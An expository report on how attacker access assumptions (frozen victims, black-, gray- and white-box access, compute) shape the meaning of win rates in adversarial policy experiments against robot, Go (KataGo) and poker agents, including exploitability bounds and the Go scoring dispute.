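# Attacker access assumptions in adversarial policy experiments

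## Agents, frozen opponents and the parts of an attacker model

An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to make one particular game-playing or control agent fail. Researchers train such opponents to find weaknesses that ordinary matches do not reveal, even in agents that beat every normal opponent. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) did this with simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner had to get past a blocker, and the trained blocker won most games without standing up, by lying in positions that made the runner's policy go wrong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents that lose to human amateurs but beat KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human.

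Adversarial policy experiments usually report a win rate, the share of games the attacker wins against its target. How impressive that figure is depends on what access the attacker had. Some attackers can only play games and watch, while others can run a private copy of the target's neural network as often as they like. In most experiments the target also stays fixed while the attacker trains, which is itself a large advantage.

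In this report, the victim is the trained agent under attack, the adversary is the opponent policy that beats it, and the attacker is whoever trains the adversary.

### Reinforcement learning with one player and with two

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. In each state, the agent picks an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Its policy gives the probability of picking each available action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) starts from the standard formal model, the Markov decision process. This model consists of states, actions, a reward rule and a transition rule $T$, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. "Markov" means that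 the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next.

A two-player Markov game has the same parts, except that the next state depends on both players' actions. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Most work on adversarial policies uses zero-sum games because failures in other games can be harder to interpret. As Gleave and colleagues point out, even the best possible driver on a shared road can crash if another driver is determined to cause a crash, so a failure there need not reveal a flaw in the policy. Teams raise a similar difficulty. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-party* (2025) reports that a cooperative team failed far more often once a single member acted at random, so an attacker who takes over a teammate may win just by depriving the team of an ally.

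Agents for zero-sum games commonly learn by self-play, which means playing against current or past copies of themselves. The opponent then improves along with the agent. An attacker normally faces a much easier target, because the victim is frozen and doesn't improve while the attacker trains.

### What freezing the victim does

A frozen victim is one whose policy does not change while the adversary trains. Call the victim's policy $\pi_v$. On each turn the game is in a state $s$, the adversary chooses an action $a$, the victim draws an action $a_v$ from $\pi_v$, and the rules of the game produce the next state from all three. The adversary has no control over the victim's draw, and the odds of that draw in a given state never change. So the attacker can treat it as one more piece of chance in the environment, like a die with fixed weights. The victim disappears as a player and becomes part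 of the transition rule:

$$T_a(s, a) = T(s, a, a_v), \qquad a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s)$$

Written as a probability for each next state $s'$, this is a weighted average over the victim's possible replies:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{a_v} \pi_v(a_v \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, a_v)$$

The reward rule absorbs the victim in the same way, and what remains is an ordinary Markov decision process with one agent in it.

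Rock-paper-scissors shows how freezing the victim simplifies the attacker's problem. No fixed choice is safe against an opponent who adapts. But if a frozen victim plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, paper earns an average of 0.25 points a round, rock earns nothing and scissors loses 0.25, so the attacker should always play paper. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses the same reduction and calls the optimal policy in the resulting one-player problem the best response to the victim. The victim's exploitability is how far this policy pushes the victim's average score below the value of the game.

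The reduction works only if the state includes everything the victim's choice depends on. Several of the robot victims have recurrent networks with a memory of earlier moments, so strictly speaking the state must include that memory too. The victim's policy must also stay fixed, because a victim that learns during the attack changes $T_a$. Gleave and colleagues defend the frozen victim as realistic because developers of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

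An attacker can know the rules of a game such as Go without knowing $T_a$, because $T_a$ also contains $\pi_v$. An attacker who can only play against the victim does not have $\pi_v$ and so has to find a best response by trial instead of calculating it, which makes the attack a reinforcement learning problem. An attacker with a copy of the victim's network can calculate part of $T_a$ in advance and use it to look ahead.

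### How an AlphaZero-style agent chooses a move

The agents attacked in the Go experiments are modelled on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by self-play, starting from random moves and given only the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that it lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, the previous year's champion chess engine.

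AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and a number that estimates the result of the game. The two parts are usually called the policy network and the value network, although they share most of their layers. AlphaZero runs a tree search before it chooses a move, rather than just playing the one with the highest probability. The search builds a tree of possible continuations. Each step starts at the current position, follows moves already in the tree, adds one new position at the end, and evaluates it with the network. That evaluation is then included in the average for every move along the path.

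At each fork the walk takes the move $c$ with the highest score. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the score that KataGo uses:

$$\mathrm{PUCT}(c) = V(c) + 1.1 \cdot P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1 + N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average value found so far below that move, $P(c)$ is the policy network's probability for it, and $N(c)$ is the number of times the search has gone through it. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves to which the network gives high probability and which the search has not yet examined much. When the search stops, the agent picks its move according to how often the search went through each candidate. Ordinary search uses the agent's own network for both sides, so it models the opponent as playing like the agent, which an adversary does not do.

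The number of visits is the number of positions the agent examines before each move; some papers count "simulations" or "playouts" instead. At one visit, the agent plays straight from the policy network. More visits make it stronger, but the search still depends on the network to guide where it looks. Suppose the current position has had 49 visits, 24 of them through a move with probability 0.5. That move's bonus is about 0.15. An untried winning move with probability 0.001 has a bonus of about 0.008, so the search will keep trying other moves until they look much worse. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows a position where this happens to KataGo. After 50 simulations, KataGo still has not found a capture that amateurs see, because the network gave the move too low a probability.

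KataGo is Wu's open-source program of this type. Wu trained the first strong version in 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors, or about 500 processor-days. By the time of the attacks, KataGo's networks had been trained for more than 15,000 processor-days. The main victim in the Go experiments, which this report calls the 2022 KataGo network, was the strongest one available when Wang and colleagues ran their main tests. They call it Latest, while Tseng, McLean and colleagues call it base-victim in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Wang and colleagues estimate that without search it plays like a top-100 European player, and that with 4,096 visits it plays far better than the best humans. KataGo's developers publish the program's whole training history, so an attacker can download both the victim and its predecessors.

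### The rules of Go that matter here

Black and White take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group, however large, and takes it off the board. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

Human players then agree on which of the remaining stones are dead, meaning that they could not have escaped capture, and remove them before counting. Programs mostly use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which need no agreement. According to notes from the University of Alberta, a player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point that connects only to their colour. A dead stone left on the board therefore still scores for its owner, and the empty points around it that also connect to the opponent's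 stones score for neither player. As a result, a program that passes before capturing its opponent's dead stones can lose a game it would have won under human scoring.

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won by luring KataGo into such a pass, and Lan and colleagues objected that the adversary loses "based on realistic judgments". Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained on these rules and that they had configured it to play by them, with its options for human-style scoring switched off. They had also softened the rules slightly by removing stones stranded inside areas that are provably safe for the other side. The objection does not apply to their later and better-known attack, the original cyclic adversary, which wins by capturing a large ring-shaped group.

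### Five questions about the attacker

In security research, a threat model is a statement of the attacker's powers. A threat model for adversarial policies has to specify five things, which differ between the robot and Go experiments.

| Question | Gleave and colleagues (robots) | Wang and colleagues (Go) |
|---|---|---|
| What may the attacker do? | Move the opponent's body | Place stones or pass |
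| What may it see? | The victim's actions | The network's output on any position |
| How much may it play or query? | No limit | No limit, but the researchers track compute |
| Does it use older or weaker copies of the victim? | No | Yes: earlier checkpoints (saved copies from training) and victims with less search |
| May the victim change during the attack? | No | No |

The labels black-box, gray-box and white-box describe only what the attacker may see. They don't specify how many games it may play, so an attacker with a hundred games and one with a billion can both be black-box. A black-box attacker plays against the victim and sees only the victim's actions. A gray-box attacker can run the victim's network on any input and read its outputs, but not its weights or gradients (a gradient tells how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output). A white-box attacker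 can read the weights, activations or gradients directly.

Papers use the labels "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently, so it is safer to rely on the list of an attacker's powers. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies "white-box" to an attacker who knows the global state and the victims' algorithms. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, include knowledge of the weights and architecture in the term. The meaning of "black-box" varies even more. Gleave and colleagues allow the attacker unlimited play against the victim, whereas Andam and colleagues study two attackers, neither of which can see the victims' actions or query their policies.

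Andam and colleagues also note that an attack that assumes less knowledge applies to more real situations, but is harder to build and usually weaker. Gray-box access only requires the ability to run a copy of the victim, which anyone can do if the victim is an open-source program.

### Legal moves and altered inputs

An adversary in the sense used so far has the powers of an ordinary player. It can influence what the victim observes only by acting in the shared world. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a trader, whose orders appear in a rival's market data but who cannot change third parties' orders.

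An older line of work lets the attacker change the victim's input directly. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) took agents trained on four Atari games and used a white-box attack that shifted each pixel of the input image slightly, in the direction that the network's gradient showed to be most harmful. In many cases, a shift of 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 cut the agent's score by at least half. They then computed the changes on a substitute agent they had trained, first with the victim's learning algorithm and then with a different one. The attack did less damage the less the attacker knew about the victim. More recently, *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) perturbs observations using full knowledge of the victim or, when that is unavailable, a substitute. Such attacks change only what the victim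 observes, not the true state of the game, and are realistic where someone can tamper with a sensor or a data link.

Lan and colleagues applied the idea to Go, where every change to the board is visible. They added one or two "meaningless" stones to positions from recorded games, then checked whether the victim chose a losing move. The added stones could change the win rate by at most 0.1, as estimated by a strong KataGo agent running 800 simulations. On 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, adding two stones produced such a mistake in every game when the victim was KataGo with up to 25 simulations, and in 68% of the games when it used 50. Three amateur players quickly recognised the added stones as pointless in 90% of a sample of cases.

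Wang and colleagues raise two objections. First, KataGo's network also takes in the recent moves, and the altered record shows KataGo having just chosen a poor one, which makes the input unrealistic. Second, an attacker who can force the opponent's moves has easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Lan and colleagues' results give the first objection some support. When they averaged the network's output over two orderings of the recent moves, the success rate against the bare network fell from 84% to 58% with one stone and from 100% to 89% with two. So the move history explains part of the effect, but apparently not most of it.

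The second objection is decisive if the added stones are meant to win games. It matters less if they are meant to test whether a Go program plays sensibly from any legal position, which is how Lan and colleagues present them. They concede that they cannot yet steer a game into the positions they found. An adversary limited to legal moves has to do that against a victim that chooses its own replies.

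## What a winning adversary does and does not show

A high win rate against a trained agent can support three different claims. The most modest is that the agent has a weakness, meaning that some legal way of playing does better against it than it could against a perfect player. A stronger claim is that someone with a certain kind of access and a certain amount of computation can find that way of playing. The third, which matters most to the agent's owner, is that a real attacker could use it on the deployed system.

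The claim that a weakness exists depends only on the conditions of the games in which researchers measure the win rate, not on whether they built the adversary from the victim's weights, a billion practice games or a lucky guess. The claim about the resources an attack needs depends on everything the attacker used to develop it, including copies of the network, older checkpoints and a victim that stayed frozen. The claim about deployment depends on what an attacker can get in practice. The deployed system must run the same network with a similar amount of search, and it must not change before the attacker is ready. Some adversaries also need access while they play. The adversaries that Wang and colleagues trained run a copy of KataGo's network before each move to predict KataGo's replies, so the attacker needs that copy during the match as well as in training.

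### Exploitability and the lower bound

Exploitability makes the existence claim precise. Measured from the attacker's side, as in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), it is the best response's average winnings minus the value of the game, which is what the attacker would average if both sides played perfectly. Let $u(\pi_a, \pi_v)$ be the adversary's average payoff when it plays policy $\pi_a$ against the victim's policy $\pi_v$, and let $v^*$ be the value of the game to the adversary. Then

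$$\mathrm{Expl}(\pi_v) = \max_{\pi_a} u(\pi_a, \pi_v) - v^*$$

The maximum runs over every policy that the rules allow. It is at least as large as the result of any one of them, so for every legal adversary

$$u(\pi_a, \pi_v) - v^* \le \mathrm{Expl}(\pi_v)$$

The lower-bound argument does not depend on how the adversary was obtained. Timbers and colleagues note that an attacker using their method with a poor model of the victim will probably find a weaker exploit, but its result is still a valid lower bound. Even an attacker with no model and no training can produce one. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that picked random legal moves until KataGo passed, and then passed too if that would win. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, it won every game against a KataGo checkpoint that was taken about a quarter of the way through training and played without search.

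In Go, an adversary's win rate gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is zero and a win rate of $w$ gives an average payoff of $2w - 1$. A 97% win rate therefore means the victim's exploitability is at least 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. A 50% win rate gives a bound of zero, which is uninformative because exploitability is never negative.

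### A worked example

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors victim plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the games and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 per game. Always playing rock breaks even, and always playing scissors loses 0.1. No mixture of the three can do better than always playing paper, and the value of the game is zero, so the victim's exploitability is exactly 0.1.

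An attacker who knows nothing and happens to choose paper already gains 0.1 per game. A black-box attacker who wants a reason to choose paper has to watch the victim. The victim plays rock more often than an unbiased player would, by $0.4 - 1/3 = 1/15$. Over $n$ games, the standard error of an unbiased player's rock frequency is $\sqrt{2/(9n)}$, so the bias amounts to two standard errors when

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2}{9n}} = \frac{1}{15}, \qquad n = 200$$

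An attacker who always played paper and looked only at the running score would need about 276 games, because the score is noisier than the move counts. An attacker who can read the victim's probabilities doesn't need to play any. All of these attackers end up playing paper and gaining 0.1 per game, so with better access it takes fewer games to find the weakness, but the weakness is no larger.

Now suppose the attacker reads the seed of the victim's random number generator, and so knows every move in advance. This attacker wins every game and gains 1.0 per game, ten times the victim's exploitability. The inequality still holds, because the maximum covers only policies that choose a move without knowing the victim's simultaneous choice. A predictable seed could be a serious security hole in a deployed program, but it is not a fault in the victim's policy, since a victim that mixed its moves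 perfectly would lose to the same attacker.

### The conditions on the bound

An attacker can know the victim's whole policy without seeing the hidden facts of the current game. In poker, the search used by Timbers and colleagues has access to the opponent's full policy but doesn't look at the opponent's cards, though a simulation could easily reveal them. It calculates how likely each hidden hand is, given how this opponent bets, and draws hands from that distribution. A player who knew the opponent's habits perfectly could do the same at a real table.

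The distinction is easy to respect in Go because both players see the whole position. Querying a copy of KataGo's network shows the adversary how KataGo tends to respond to that position. The adversary still chooses its moves from public information, so its wins count towards the bound.

The attacker must also follow the rules of the game in question. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), the attacker removes some of the victim's legal moves. In the largest version of Leduc poker tested, a simplified game with a few thousand states, the attacker had a 4.8-fold advantage over random removal. This is evidence of how much the agents depend on a few key decisions, but it does not bound their exploitability at poker, where no player can remove an opponent's legal moves.

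Finally, the victim must have the same settings as the agent that the claim is about. Wang and colleagues built a defended version of KataGo that could not pass early, and one of their adversaries learned to steer it into a seki, a standoff in which the side that moves first loses stones. The right move there is to pass, which the defended version could not do. That adversary beat it consistently but lost to undefended KataGo, so its wins were evidence only about the defended version. Wang and colleagues had also trained the original cyclic adversary against the defended version, so they tested it against undefended KataGo as well, and it still won nearly every game.

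The inequality concerns a true average, which a finite match only estimates. Against KataGo with ten million visits, the cyclic adversary won 72% of 50 games. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 58% to 84%, so the attack works at that level of search, but its strength is uncertain.

### Why a failed attack gives no upper bound

A victim is hard to exploit only if every legal policy does badly against it. A failed attack shows this for only one policy, or for the few reached during training. In the rock-paper-scissors example, an attacker who always plays scissors loses 0.1 per game, even though the victim is exploitable by 0.1.

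Researchers can measure how much an attack misses only when they can calculate how much a perfect opponent would win. Timbers and colleagues did this for a victim that plays two-player limit Texas hold'em at random. Perfect opponents in the two seats would win a combined 8,800 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. An older search method designed for poker found 5,690 of these, and their own learned search found 7,960. A researcher with only the older method would have reported less than two-thirds of the true figure and could not have detected the shortfall from the result alone.

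In small games, exact methods can find the strongest possible attack. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) solves for the best response by linear programming instead of training an attacker, so its exploitability figures are exact values rather than bounds. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) calculates the most that any player could win from a given opponent in toy poker games, then reports what fraction of this its own agent wins. Knowing this maximum makes it possible to tell a weak attack from a strong victim. Nobody can compute it for Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible states.

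Researchers without an upper bound can at least try several attacks. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three attackers by different methods and reports the best result as a lower bound. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) is similarly careful about Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Trained opponents averaged a reward of about 1.0 against an early version of Solly and did worse against later ones. The later versions may have fewer weaknesses, or their remaining weaknesses may be harder for this kind of opponent to learn to exploit.

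*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does not keep this distinction. It trains one exploiter against each of its fighting-game agents and reports the exploiter's success rate as the agent's exploitability, with figures between 0.90 and 0.96 for three training methods. Rates that high leave little doubt that the agents are weak, but a low rate would have been much harder to interpret, because a serious weakness can stay hidden for a long time. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it in these ways before they did.

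### Games without luck or hidden information

Exploitability is an informative measure in poker, where an agent can be slightly or very exploitable. It is much less informative in chess and Go, which have no dice or hidden cards. Suppose the victim is also deterministic, and that it once loses a game from the side that would win with perfect play. An attacker can then repeat the same moves, get the same replies and win every time. That one loss makes the victim as exploitable as possible, so a program that loses to ordinary opponents once in a million games gets the same score as one that loses to everybody. Real programs usually have some randomness in their search or move choice, which makes exact replay harder but does not make the measure much more useful.

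Perfect play in Go is infeasible, so Wang and colleagues knew before they started that KataGo must have weaknesses. Some critics thought this made the result unsurprising. A LessWrong thread on the work, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, quotes one who pointed out that textbooks already explain why plain self-play can produce exploitable agents. Wang and colleagues replied that most of the machine learning experts they asked had expected the attack to fail. Both can be right, because the critic was talking about whether weaknesses exist and the experts about whether anyone could find one. Self-play tends to remove the exploits that are easy to discover, so the remaining ones could have been too hard to find. For the same reason, Timbers and colleagues examine how hard an exploit is to learn in these games as well as whether one exists.

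Tseng and colleagues define an agent's training-compute robustness as the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats the agent at a chosen rate while using no more computation per move than the agent does. This minimum covers all possible training methods, and nobody can try them all, so an experiment can only show that the minimum is no higher than the computation the researchers used. A successful attack thus gives a lower bound on exploitability and an upper bound on the computation needed to attack, while a failed attack gives neither bound.

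The compute an attacker needs also depends heavily on access. An attacker who can copy the victim's weights gets, without any training, an opponent that wins half its games against the victim. An attacker without the weights can still reach a 50% win rate by repeating the victim's whole training run, so reaching that rate takes at most as much compute as that run.

### When the adversary is simply a better player

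Any program that beats KataGo gives a lower bound on its exploitability, even if it wins by playing better Go, which few people would call an attack. Win rate alone can rank an ordinary opponent above a trained adversary. Tseng and colleagues retrained a KataGo network through nine rounds of attack and defence, then tested it at 4,096 visits. The adversary they had trained to beat it won 59% of the games, while the 2022 KataGo network, which had not been trained to attack anything, won 66%.

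Wang and colleagues try to rule out such cases. They track how much computation the adversary uses in training and in play, since an attacker could otherwise just train KataGo for longer or let it search more deeply. They also look for non-transitivity, here a cycle in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats a third player, and the third player beats the adversary. No such cycle could occur if skill alone determined who wins. The rock-paper-scissors attack passes this test. Always playing paper gains 0.1 per game from the victim, the victim gains 0.1 from a player who always chooses scissors, and scissors beats paper every time.

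In the Go experiments, the third player was one of the researchers, a novice, who beat the passing adversary overwhelmingly and the original cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The cyclic adversary also played more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS Go server, where it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. It was at a disadvantage in these games because it used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves. The researchers suspect that a better model of humans would not have helped much, since their adversaries often do badly even against other KataGo checkpoints. They did not test this, but a better model would have to make up an enormous difference in skill to break the cycle.

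A cycle is good evidence that the adversary exploits something specific to the victim, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it doesn't. A very strong Go program that could also capture KataGo's ring-shaped groups would beat the novice too, so the test would not detect the weakness.

Tseng and colleagues propose a criterion based on the victim's mistakes. They call an agent human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not consistently and deliberately get a much better result by taking over some of its decisions at moments an all-knowing observer picks. A human-robust Go program can still lose to a better program, but one that loses to the cyclic attack is not human-robust, because an amateur can almost always escape the attack by capturing the adversary's stones inside the ring in time.

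A win rate below half can still matter. Wang and colleagues later trained an adversary that won 47% of its games against a KataGo network that had some training on cyclic positions. That rate is worthless as a bound on exploitability, since a copy of the victim would do better. But the adversary won by capturing ring-shaped groups, which means the victim was still making mistakes that an amateur would avoid.

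### The dispute over scoring

The first version of the Go paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, appeared in 2022 and relied entirely on the passing exploit. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary claims one corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo and scatters weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones, but it passes before doing so and loses the territory around them.

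Like Lan and colleagues, Go players in the LessWrong thread objected that humans would award these games to KataGo. Some argued that KataGo had learned under more human-like rules and so was losing a game it had never trained to play. A co-author of the paper replied that the network receives the current rules as an input. KataGo's training rules relax scoring only for stones that could not survive even if their owner made unlimited moves in a row. The stones in the published games do not meet that condition, so KataGo would have lost under every version of area scoring it has supported. The critic who had argued the point most strongly checked the definition and withdrew the claim.

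The experiments also support Wang and colleagues. In 250 games without search, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move it predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by about 86. When they stopped it from passing early, the same adversary lost all 1,600 games, so the passes caused the losses. A little search is usually enough for KataGo to find that a second pass would lose the game, and it then plays on. More search would not have made a difference if KataGo had passed because it was playing by human conventions.

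The objectors have a better case about deployment. According to the thread, Wu, KataGo's creator, reproduced the mistake in the bare network but found that even a tiny search stopped it. The 2022 abstract reported a win rate above 80% against KataGo with nearly superhuman search. The 2023 paper reports a weaker result for its passing adversary, which won 88% of games at 8 visits with a perfect model of KataGo's search, won 8% at 16 visits, and could not exploit KataGo at 32 or more. Few people run the program with so little search.

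Exploitability is defined in terms of a payoff that depends on the scoring rule, so the same games can support different conclusions. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, they are evidence that KataGo's bare network is highly exploitable. Under human scoring, KataGo wins them, so they are not evidence of exploitability. The exploit poses a real risk to an operator who enters the bare network in a computer tournament with Tromp-Taylor scoring, but little risk to one who runs KataGo with ordinary search against people on a Go server.

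## Black-box play against a frozen victim

Most later work on adversarial policies starts from the threat model that Gleave and colleagues introduced for simulated robots: black-box access, no limit on the number of games and a frozen victim. The attacker may not alter the victim's input directly. Gleave explained this restriction in a podcast interview with Filan (2020), arguing that anyone who can add arbitrary noise to a robot's sensors already has much easier ways to break the robot.

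### The four robot games

Gleave and colleagues used published agents from Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI as their victims, so that nobody could blame the results on bad training. Bansal's team had trained the agents in pairs by self-play, each against random older versions of its opponent, for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. At each time step, both robots observe the scene and apply forces to their joints.

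The games run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each robot observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, but only the positions of its opponent's joints. An adversary that doesn't touch the victim can therefore change only the part of the victim's input that describes the adversary's pose, which is 24 numbers for a humanoid and 15 for the four-legged robot called an ant.

| Game | Victims | The adversary wins if | Result compared with normal opponents |
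|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 1 runner | the runner does not reach the finish line | 86%, against 47% |
| Kick and Defend | 3 kickers | no goal goes in and the adversary stays near the goal | Better against most victims |
| Sumo Humans | 3 humanoid wrestlers | it is still standing after the victim falls | 88%, 62% and 45%; worse against the last two victims |
| Sumo Ants | 4 ant wrestlers | it is still standing after the victim falls | Poor |

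In both asymmetric games, the adversary has the easier role, because a goalie or a blocker wins by default when the victim malfunctions. Gleave told Filan that the team tried an adversarial kicker in early experiments, found that the goalie worked a little better, and did not return to the kicker after improving the method. An adversarial kicker would have to make the goalie fail and then score, which Gleave expected to be harder to learn.

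### Learning an attack from wins and losses

The adversary learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that alternates between playing and adjusting the policy. The adversary plays a batch of games with its current policy $\pi_k$. A second network estimates how well the adversary can expect to do from each state. Comparing the actual results with this estimate gives each action an advantage $\hat{A}$, which is positive if the action turned out better than expected. PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, write the quantity that the new policy $\pi$ should maximise as

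$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\,\min\left\{\rho\,\hat{A},\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho;\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right\}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_k(a \mid s)}$$

The ratio $\rho$ measures how much more likely the action has become, and the clip limits how far one batch can push it. Gleave and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.2$, so if an action had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.12 would not increase PPO's objective any further. The limit is useful because the batch was collected with the old policy and doesn't reliably show how a very different policy would perform.

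Every policy and estimate in this formula belongs to the adversary. The victim affects the calculation only through the states that the adversary observes and the final result, so PPO needs neither the victim's weights nor a record of the victim's actions.

Gleave and colleagues rewarded the adversary for winning and penalised it for losing or drawing, but only at the end of each game. Training lasted 20 million time steps, less than 3% as long as the victims' training, and took about eight hours on four processor cores. At 16,384 steps per batch, that is about 1,220 rounds of play and adjustment. The team also ran 100 random trials on two of the games to choose PPO's settings, and kept the best of five training runs for each victim. An attacker limited to a certain number of games would need to count those played in all of these trials and runs.

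A policy that moves at random wins less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass, so at the start of training nearly every game returns the same penalty. Gleave told Filan that he had expected training on such a sparse reward to fail, and that his co-author Michael Dennis had persisted with it.

### Where the attack beat ordinary opponents

Gleave and colleagues measured each win rate over 1,000 games, so chance shifts it by only two or three percentage points. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of games and the blocker from Bansal's team won 47%, a far larger difference.

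Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the adversary's success in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, although the runner may never have met an opponent lying on the ground. The researchers also tested an opponent that moved at random and one that applied no force. Both won less than 1% of games in these two environments, even though random movement looks much like the adversary's flailing to a human observer. The evidence from Kick and Defend is less clear, because the same two opponents won 30% to 50% of games as goalie. The kickers evidently miss often without any interference, so an adversarial goalie's win rate means little until one subtracts the win rate of a goalie that applies no force.

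Falling loses the game in Sumo Humans, so the adversary cannot lie down. It learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. The adversary won 62% and 45% of games against the other two victims, less than the best of Bansal's ordinary opponents. Kneeling works about as well as wrestling, which is odd, but an attacker who wanted to beat those two victims would have done better to download that opponent.

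The sumo figures also depend on a rule change. Bansal's team had declared a tie when a wrestler fell before its opponent touched it. Gleave and colleagues counted such a fall as a loss, so that an attack without contact could win. As in the dispute over Go scoring, the victims were judged under a different rule from the one they had trained under. The mismatch matters less here, because a wrestler that falls over untouched has plainly malfunctioned under either rule. But some of the adversary's wins might have been ties under the original rule.

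The attack did poorly in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues had predicted that victims would be easier to attack when the adversary controls more of their input. The result fit that prediction, since an ant adversary controls 15 numbers in the victim's input and a humanoid controls 24. But the ant's stability confounds the comparison, as Gleave acknowledged to Filan. An ant has four legs and a low centre of mass, so it stays upright with almost constant forces on its joints, while a humanoid must constantly balance. Filan suggested pitting an ant adversary against a humanoid victim to separate the two explanations, but Bansal's team had not trained victims for that match.

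### The masked victim

A blocker that wins might simply be in the way. To find out, Gleave and colleagues built a masked version of each victim. They left the network's weights alone and replaced the part of its input that describes the opponent's position with a fixed value, taken from a typical starting position. The masked runner therefore behaves as if its opponent never moves. The researchers then played the same adversary, without retraining it, against both versions. The blockers' win rates in You Shall Not Pass were:

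| | Normal runner | Masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The masked runner, which could not see the adversary, won 99% of its games. Masking would not have helped if the adversary had been winning by obstructing the runner, so the adversary wins because of what the runner observes. The runner could reach the line easily if it ignored its opponent. The other games show a similar but weaker pattern. Neither blocker is better overall, since the adversary does better than the normal blocker against a runner that can see it but worse against a masked one.

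Masking helps diagnose the attack but would make a poor defence. The masked runner loses most of its games to a normal blocker that stands in its path, and an adversary trained against the masked runner could presumably learn to do the same.

The diagnosis also required more access than the attack. The researchers rewrote the runner's input and, for another test, recorded the activations inside the victim's network, neither of which an attacker limited to playing games could have done. They fitted a statistical model to the victim's activations during play against a normal opponent, then used it to measure how typical the victim's activations were against other opponents. Activations against the adversary were the least typical, even less so than those against an opponent that moved randomly.

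Neither test explains why a particular pose makes the victim fall. Gleave offered Filan a guess, using the kicker as an example. During self-play, the kicker may learn to predict which way the goalie will dive from the position of its limbs, and to adjust its step to match. An adversary that twists its limbs into an extreme position would exaggerate that cue, and the kicker could adjust so much that it loses its balance.

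### The argument for a frozen victim

Gleave and colleagues justify a frozen victim by arguing that each new version of a safety-critical system needs expensive real-world trials. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-party* makes the same argument for self-driving cars. It estimates that retraining a driving agent over millions of practice episodes and then evaluating it again takes years.

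Gleave acknowledges that the assumption helps the attacker a great deal. He told Filan he had some sympathy for the victim, because someone who could give Gleave himself amnesia and play him at chess again and again would probably find a move that reliably made him do something stupid. A victim that learned from its defeats might escape this, but it would have to learn very fast. Reinforcement learning usually needs a lot of experience, and an agent could lose a great many games of football before gathering even a million time steps.

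The argument from testing costs supports assuming that the victim rarely changes, which is slightly weaker than assuming it never does. The attacker needs to have the attack ready before the next update. Eight hours is short enough for almost any update schedule, but that figure comes from a fast simulator. A game of You Shall Not Pass lasts at most 500 time steps, so 20 million steps amount to at least 40,000 games. An attacker who had to play them against a single deployed system would need its operator to leave it unchanged while it failed more and more often.

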